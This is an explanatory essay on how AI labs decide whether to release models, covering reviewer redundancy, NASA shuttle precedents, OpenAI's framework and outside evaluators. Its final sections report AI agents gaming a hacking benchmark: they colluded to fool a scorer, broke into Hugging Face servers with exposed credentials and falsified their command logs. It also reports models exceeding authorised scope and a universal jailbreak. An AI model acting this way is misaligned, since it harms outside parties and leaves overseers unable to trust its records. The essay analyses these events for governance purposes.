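*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models several actors who each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if their estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four actors and 58% for five.

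In this model, all the actors want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the most optimistic actor decides for the whole group, and that actor is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. This problem would exist without commercial racing, though racing could make it worse.

The curse can undo much of the benefit of a lab's careful internal review. Suppose three labs build similar models and each gives two independent reviewers a veto, so that each lab would release only 4 of 100 unsafe models. If the labs also err independently of each other, between 11 and 12 of the 100 would be released by at least one lab. Shared error between labs would reduce this number, because the labs would more often make mistakes on the same models.

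Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor who knows about the curse should ask what must be true for its own decision to make a difference. If one lab's choice to release matters, every other lab must have decided against releasing, which suggests that the one lab's estimate of the release's value is too high. Sensible bidders at an auction reason in the same way, since the winner is often the person who has most overestimated the prize. For a simple case where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the researchers calculate that each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four actors only if its estimate is above 1.

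Few people could do this calculation for a real AI model, so the paper also considers rules that don't require it. The actors could share their evidence, hold a vote or obey an existing institution, even if they privately disagree with the result. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the risks together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

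If countries disagree, obeying national law only shifts the problem to the national level, because the most permissive country may allow the work. A vote raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to carry out the project can vote, that excludes anyone who thought it too dangerous and so never developed the ability. Among AI labs, it would exclude companies that had chosen not to build the model.

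The same mathematics applies in reverse to vetoes. When any one participant can block an initiative, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group blocks too many. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each permanent member can veto a resolution. By their reasoning, a safety reviewer who is one of several people with a veto should require stronger evidence before using it than one who decides alone. But their calculation assumes that good and bad outcomes are equally likely and of similar size. If a bad release could cause a catastrophe and a delay would lose only a few months of revenue, too many vetoes may still do less harm than too few.

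One objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" whether their principle would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The second reply seems relevant to labs. Telling employees to defer to the majority could make things worse if they are already afraid to speak, but telling each company to defer makes more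 sense when several are eager to release.

### Reviewers who rely on each other

People, unlike engines, know that they have colleagues. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan used this difference to argue, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. Extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* set out three mechanisms by which this could happen.

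Adding a component to a system can create new ways for the whole system to fail. A second jet engine can keep a plane in the air when the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new outside evaluator with access to a lab's saved models may notice a danger, but someone could also steal the models from that evaluator.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. Suppose each of the two reviewers with a veto catches 70% of unsafe models instead of 80%. Misses rise from 4 to 9 per 100 unsafe models, still fewer than the 20 that a single careful reviewer would miss. If each catches only 55%, the pair misses about as many as the single reviewer, and the lab still has nearly twice as many false stops.

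*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows that the benefit of adding guards depends on how much people are assumed to shirk as the force grows. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard has a separate chance of stopping an attack, the force does best with two guards, at 84%, and is useless with six. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The force then improved to about 92% with five guards and declined only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it became almost perfect and stayed that way well beyond 15 guards. Bunn notes that no public data show which assumption is right.

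Bunn also argues that people can be more effective when they are not alone. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, but they might stand and fight if there were more of them. Similarly, a lone safety researcher who expects executives to overrule her may say nothing, but speak up if a colleague shares her concern. The second reviewer would then increase the first one's catch rate.

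The third mechanism is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because of a safeguard. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported a delay because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed. Sagan's account is only one interpretation of the decision, and others emphasise pressure to launch or a culture that had gradually come to accept abnormal risks. Still, it shows how trust in a backup can lead people to miss an error that affects the backup too.

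Having a second reviewer could lead a lab to overcompensate by developing riskier models. If the reviewers judge independently and either can veto a release, the number of unsafe models would have to rise from 100 to 500 before misses returned to 20. If they judged identically in half of cases and independently in the rest, a rise to 167 would be enough.

A computer simulation partly supports Sagan's argument. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan modelled officials who respond to weak security by hiring more guards. Security improved at first, then fell as the force outgrew its supervision and became easier for attackers to infiltrate. Shirking made the system less efficient and worsened this effect. Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation shows what follows if Sagan's mechanisms operate as described,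 but not how strong they are among real guards or reviewers.

### Bargaining, exaggeration and adaptation

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation wants the same thing and that each person says only yes or no. The first assumption doesn't hold for the two executives, because they weigh misses and false stops differently. People who want different things have reasons to do more than report what they believe.

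Safety staff may bargain, accepting a limited release now in return for stronger monitoring of the next model, or dropping a weak objection to save their influence for a more serious one. Such a compromise is hard to classify as a miss or a false stop, because a release to a hundred trusted customers, for example, could limit the harm if the model is unsafe and still earn revenue if it is safe.

They may also exaggerate. Suppose a safety researcher believes that p is 2% and wants to block the release, but knows that the executive making the decision will block it only if p is above 4.8%. She has a reason to say 5%. If the executive suspects this, he will discount her estimates, and when she does believe that p is 5%, he may assume it is 2% and release the model. Product staff have a reason to understate p. Both sides can end up with less usable information than they started with, even though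 neither has misread a test.

Reviewers also adapt to the rule and to each other, so their error rates may not stay fixed as the arithmetic above assumes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the way an organisation arranges its decisions influences the errors its members make. A reviewer with a veto may become more hesitant to object because her objection alone will stop the release. One whose objection counts only if a colleague agrees may object more freely. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict before starting work, he may copy it, repeating any error instead of judging independently.

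A lab can keep reviewers from copying each other by having each one write down a verdict before they talk. They should still talk afterwards, because a count of votes leaves out the facts behind each vote. In the hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups that started out divided did better than groups that started out agreeing on a wrong candidate, mainly because the divided groups discussed their information more intensively.

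## How a safety objection moves through a lab

Writing down a verdict before the meeting helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model, when asked to repair a customer's server, sometimes breaks into a neighbouring server to finish the job. She thinks the company shouldn't sell the model yet. What happens to her objection depends mostly on rules the company wrote for itself.

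### From a test result to a recommendation

The fullest public version of those rules is the April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, scores that suggest a model may have reached the High or Critical level. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. The framework doesn't specify who writes this report. If the writer thinks the break-ins are a quirk of the test, the tester's finding may end up in an appendix or be left out.

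The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts attack the model. The group considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores, so a product manager can argue that a high score is an artefact, and the tester can argue that a low score is misleading. The tester's argument has some support, because OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

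For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One break-in on a test server does far less harm than that, so the tester has to argue that it is a sign the model could do much worse.

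The group then recommends a release, more testing, or different conditions and stronger safeguards. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a tester will probably find it easier to keep the model away from customers' servers than to stop the release.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The chair makes the group's final decisions, and so can recommend release even if the other members object. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

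The tester can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may hold back very sensitive information. She can also report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is applying it. OpenAI promises to investigate possible violations, but the framework doesn't require it to delay the release while it investigates. There may also be no violation to find if everyone followed the procedure and she simply thinks the remaining risk is too high.

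### Who can overrule the executives

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, it gave seats to several people whose work the committee would review, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. OpenAI later made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards and testing for the US government.

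Formally, these directors have unusual freedom to say no. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission when deciding about safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Directors are therefore not supposed to weigh lost revenue. But the company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. By the time a director hears about the break-ins, the finding may have passed through a Capabilities Report, a recommendation and a briefing, and the people who prepared the briefing may already favour the release.

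OpenAI's history also gives a reason to doubt that a board's formal power is enough. In November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode shows that directors need employees and investors to go along with them, but it wasn't a release dispute that the safety side lost, since a law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused the removal. A board that tried to delay one model might well succeed, because employees and investors would find that much easier to accept than the removal of a popular chief executive.

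Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the work differently. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together after asking for comments from inside and outside the company. Staff could report violations to that officer anonymously, and reports about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and last updated it in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, must now both approve decisions that rest partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already create.

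| Lab and text | Who advises | Who decides | Who else has power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic, October 2024, with the 2026 change | Staff and outside experts who comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust must approve a decision based partly on marginal risk |
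| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council | No higher body named |

Marginal risk matters to the tester because the easiest answer to her objection is "other companies already sell something like this." That can be a good answer, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is on sale. OpenAI also allows the argument, and may lower its safeguards if another lab releases a comparable model without comparable protections. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other lab. Anthropic's rule puts the argument in front of people who didn't build the model, but OpenAI doesn't require a separate board vote.

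None of the three texts gives the tester a clear right to appeal a judgement she merely disagrees with. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly rely on such frameworks to hold labs accountable. If a lab leaves something out of its framework, it may therefore not have to report it either.

### Deadlines, thresholds and summaries

Executives may set a launch date before the safety test results are in. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. According to The Decoder, there were reports by the spring of 2025 that the company had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4.

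The danger of a short review depends on how quickly the tests find flaws. If every day of testing has the same chance of exposing a flaw, and finding it takes 60 days on average, one week will expose it about 11% of the time and six months about 95%. If automated tests found the same flaw in six days on average, a week would be enough 69% of the time. OpenAI argues for automated tests partly on the grounds that they suit more frequent releases. Relying on them is fine for flaws they are built to detect, but the tester found the break-ins by looking at what the model did on an ordinary repair job. The framework sets no minimum time for this kind of work.

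Vague thresholds let both sides claim to be following the rules. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Reviewers might disagree about whether five systems count as "many". Safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that also has no numerical definition. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody could have listed in 2025 the attacks a model would invent in 2026. But whoever makes the final decision, rather than the tester, gets to interpret the wording.

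A warning can also be missed or ignored before anyone treats it as an objection. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. No court has tested this allegation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The right fix depends on whether the signs were missed or ignored. Better monitoring would have helped if nobody noticed them, but if someone noticed and couldn't get a response, it would have produced more warnings for people to ignore.

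### Who has to prove what

Whether a lab releases a model can depend on who has the burden of proof, even when everyone agrees about the facts and the acceptable risk. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of serious harm is between 0.5% and 10%, and everyone agrees that the most they would accept is 1%. If the product team has to prove that the risk is below 1%, it fails and the lab holds the model back. If the tester has to prove that the risk is above 1%, she fails and the lab releases it.

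NASA lost two space shuttles after debates in which the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of their coldest previous launch. The forecast was far colder. The engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals on that earlier flight, but they couldn't say at what temperature the seals would fail. NASA officials attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers gave way, as in Sagan's account. Normally the contractor had to prove that a launch was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the people at the meeting were determined to launch and left it to the engineers to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe.

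The engineers had better evidence than they made it appear. The charts they discussed concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. The seals had heat damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all four launches below 65°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven damaged ones is C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626, or about one in 300. Nobody did this calculation that evening, but it would have been unnecessary if NASA had kept the usual burden of proof, because the engineers' doubts would have been enough to delay the launch.

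The officials who gave final approval for the launch also didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it. The objection had been debated and overruled, and nobody reported it to the next level.

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit and tried three times to get them. Managers turned them down, partly because nobody could show a mandatory need for the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the engineers were in the position of "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". To prove it, they needed the photographs they had been refused. A safety researcher who asks for three more weeks of testing can get stuck in the same way if executives will delay a launch only for a danger she has already demonstrated.

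The engineers' analysis also became less clear on its way to managers. One slide had a reassuring title about earlier tests in which foam had struck the shuttle's tiles. Figures near the bottom showed that the foam that hit Columbia was about 640 times as large as the foam in those tests (1,920 cubic inches against 3). A manager could easily read the slide without realising that the tests barely applied. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard.

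The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A project manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would then have to persuade engineers whose budget didn't depend on the launch. NASA later moved this authority to its field centres, but the technical experts still don't report to the projects they judge.

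OpenAI's advisory group differs from this design in almost every respect, since it can only make recommendations and the executives responsible for releases choose its members. Still, the design would be hard for an AI lab to copy directly. NASA had thousands of written requirements, so its engineers could point to the one that a project wanted to waive. AI labs have few requirements that definite, so an authority over waivers would be of little use to them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* does argue for shifting the burden of proof, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The proposal covers training but not sales, and in September 2026 the company was still working on the rules.

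Engineers with a stronger voice can still be overruled. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely that July, though this doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, he had heard the objections and the reasons for them, and he had to explain why he was going ahead.

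### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is the best-documented recent case of a worrying test result slowing a lab down. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that OpenAI had concluded the night before, from evidence only a few days old, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI's later *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, as a second reason for tightening its safeguards.

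By 1 September OpenAI was sure of the rating, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on them, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

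The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so a reviewer who wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that these aren't "many" systems. OpenAI interpreted the word cautiously. In August, it had also acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof, which is roughly what the engineers at Thiokol had wanted NASA to do.

But the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning and two days after announcing the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with other defenders to follow. Ordinary customers got a version with more safeguards, which OpenAI admitted would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In effect, OpenAI chose to interrupt some of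 its users' legitimate work rather than needlessly hold back the whole model.

The case for releasing Astra rested on tests of its behavior. On a set of jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model ignore its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone, because an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers will succeed, since real attempts aren't independent and other layers, such as automated classifiers, may catch what the model doesn't refuse.

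OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests. With no attempts in 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence), and with none in 1,000 it could be about 0.3%. That difference matters for a model that many thousands of people will use. OpenAI had focused on training Astra to respect restrictions of this kind, but an outsider can't tell from the post how closely the training resembled the test, or how Astra would behave if the opportunity to cheat looked different.

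It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), while some work on Astra continued under the new controls. Defenders can argue that those controls were the missing standard and that Astra wasn't rated Critical until September, but critics can object that OpenAI was still writing the standard while developing the model it applied to. The September post sets out what the safeguards must prevent but gives no measurable level they had to reach, so outsiders can't settle the question.

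Under the framework, the chief executive or his designee would have made the decision to release Astra. In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI refers only to "we" and doesn't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone dissented or whether the board's committee looked at the decision. Worried staff may have persuaded reluctant executives, or everyone may have agreed as soon as they saw the results.

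### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This failure is close to the hypothetical tester's complaint about the server. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

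Much less is public about this decision than about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's November post mentions the model in half a sentence. Outsiders don't know who first objected, how often the model exceeded its scope, how serious the worst case was, or what result would now be good enough for a release. Comparing the results with those for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model a few weeks earlier, would be useful but would require the same tests on both models.

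OpenAI probably also gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 than it would have by holding back GPT-6. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so a delay meant forgoing only the improvement between the two versions, and a fairly small probability of serious harm would have justified that. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can withhold a model it has planned to sell, but weaker evidence about what the company would do if it had nothing comparable on the market and a competitor had just released something better.

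### Separate safety teams or safety staff everywhere

OpenAI has repeatedly set up separate safety teams and then broken them up. Its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, lasted less than a year. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved some of its members to other groups, according to Carrier Management (2024). Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Of the five technical and policy leaders who joined the first Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, three left the company or moved to other work within a year. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and distributed its work among other groups. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety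 Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites the Financial Times for this, which linked the move to a restructuring before OpenAI's planned stock market listing. The report appeared on 17 August, during the Astra review.

Safety staff in a product group work for someone with a launch date to meet. If the tester's manager also decides her pay and promotion, she has a reason to describe the break-ins as a minor problem, and she may not notice that she is doing it. She will also pick up her colleagues' assumptions about what customers do with the model, including some that are wrong. And when each product group has one or two safety people, five groups may notice the same odd behaviour without anyone realising that all five have seen it.

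Moving safety staff into product and research teams does have advantages. They see the model every day and can change it while changes are still easy, whereas a separate team may get a nearly finished product and be able to ask only for a delay. They also learn things that nobody thought to put in a report, like the scattered facts in the hidden-profile experiments. As Superalignment's complaint about computing power suggests, a formally independent team can still depend on its rivals for every experiment. A separate team is also easier to abolish than safety work spread across twenty teams.

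OpenAI's record can't settle the argument. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about six weeks after the news that it had dissolved the Preparedness team, so it could evidently still stop a release without that team. But this was soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company would have been more cautious under almost any arrangement. The reorganisations also coincided with changes of leadership, strategy and models, and OpenAI hasn't published how many concerns its staff raised before and after each reorganisation, or what became of them.

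NASA's later arrangement suggests that engineers can work beside a project every day while someone outside it sets their pay and hears their objections. A lab could do the same by having the tester sit with the product team but report to a head of safety, who could take the break-ins to the board's committee without asking the executive in charge of the launch. This would make the work somewhat less efficient and probably end some friendships, and it would fail if the chief executive could replace the head of safety at will. It also wouldn't help with a flaw that none of the lab's tests can find.

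## Outside evaluators and disputes over access and publication

An outside evaluator who tests differently from a lab may find a flaw that the lab's own tests miss. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two, but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early access had helped the team understand how the product was built, and the team had time to return to a result that looked harmless. With less access or less time, CAISI might have reported the two weaknesses as unimportant.

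### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the model, enough time, the freedom to choose its questions and publish the answers, and an income that doesn't depend on those answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that many evaluators get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

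An evaluator who can only send questions to a model may be unable to tell whether it refuses every dangerous request because it is safe or because it has recognised the test. Reading the model's written reasoning can help distinguish the two, and OpenAI gave some outside testers of GPT-5 this access, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

An evaluator who can't choose the questions can do accurate work that misleads people. If a lab asks only whether a model helps with biological weapons, a reassuring answer is no evidence about whether it helps with hacking, but the lab can still advertise that outsiders tested the model.

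Control over publication can mislead people even when every published report is true. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 20. If labs approve all 80 favourable reports and only 5 of the others, the public sees 85 reports, of which about 6% describe a serious problem. Readers who knew there had been 100 reviews could guess what the missing 15 contained. But contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside testers to get written approval before publishing and made the terms of the agreement confidential. The contracts also classed an unreleased model's outputs, and the evaluator's work based on them, as confidential, so an evaluator who found a danger before release couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's permission.

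OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the result. It also published the excerpts voluntarily. But a tester who wants to be hired again may still worry about an unfavourable result, even if it won't affect payment for the current work.

### The unverified fix for GPT-5.5

In April 2026 experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem. According to OpenAI, other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak. The institute could not run the tests it needed to verify that final version,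 and OpenAI released the model to the public.

OpenAI may well have been right, and Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. But a second test could have narrowed this factual dispute. Suppose breaking the original safeguards takes six hours on average, with the same chance of success in each hour. If the fix had achieved nothing, a team that tried again for 18 hours would fail only about 5% of the time. However, one success after six hours is weak evidence of the average. If the true average was 20 hours, the team would fail about 41% of the time even against unchanged safeguards, so it would need to test for longer to be confident that the fix had worked.

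The same gap had appeared three years earlier. After testing GPT-4, METR, then called ARC Evals, warned that a reliable judgement would require it to experiment on the version OpenAI deployed and to do its own fine-tuning (additional training). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the warning. Labs can avoid the problem, at least sometimes. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers of its o3 model both early versions and the final candidates for launch.

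Transformer concludes that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should decide whether to release a model. A smaller change, requiring labs to publish an evaluator's statement of which version it had tested, would also have helped. Labs could still release a model with an unverified fix, but customers would know that nobody outside the lab had checked the fix.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, copies of its models working on their own. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Some of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared store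 of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so submitting the flags directly would have worked.

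The agents instead set out to fool the scorer. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances but give the others information. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show how the scorer worked, and by the next afternoon they were running commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers".

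METR also found that some agents had learned to falsify the record of which commands they ran. It found clear signs of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. These were all small, obvious trials, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better falsifications, which would be harder to notice. A review of a lab's logs is unreliable if the models can rewrite them, which is a problem for every evaluator.

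### Seven questions and six days

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in public the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. That was a reasonable question, and the impossible tasks did turn out to matter, but it was also the one most likely to make the models look less alarming.

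Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company planned to fix them. The study period ended on 13 July, but the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. METR could therefore explain the attack in detail without judging whether OpenAI should have prevented it. California's attorney general later took a similar question to court.

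People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. According to Hindustan Times, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

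OpenAI planned to have METR's investigators on its premises for two days, but invited them back twice, for six days in total. The extra time changed the results. At first, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can't show what share of the agents joined the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents in them had used the message board. METR learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent, usually the one giving out assignments.

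METR had set a higher standard for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR asked for: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators received nearly all the relevant transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search the training data or run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model. Without it, METR couldn't test whether the agents would have behaved differently under other conditions, such as a clearer instruction to stay off other companies' servers.

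Three people also couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model accounted for about 5% of the attackers. In one case, the model reading a transcript failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When METR asked for a second review, another copy erred in the same direction, suggesting that the first had overstated the problem. METR checked samples by hand and saw no sign of deliberate lying, but acknowledged that it might have missed it.

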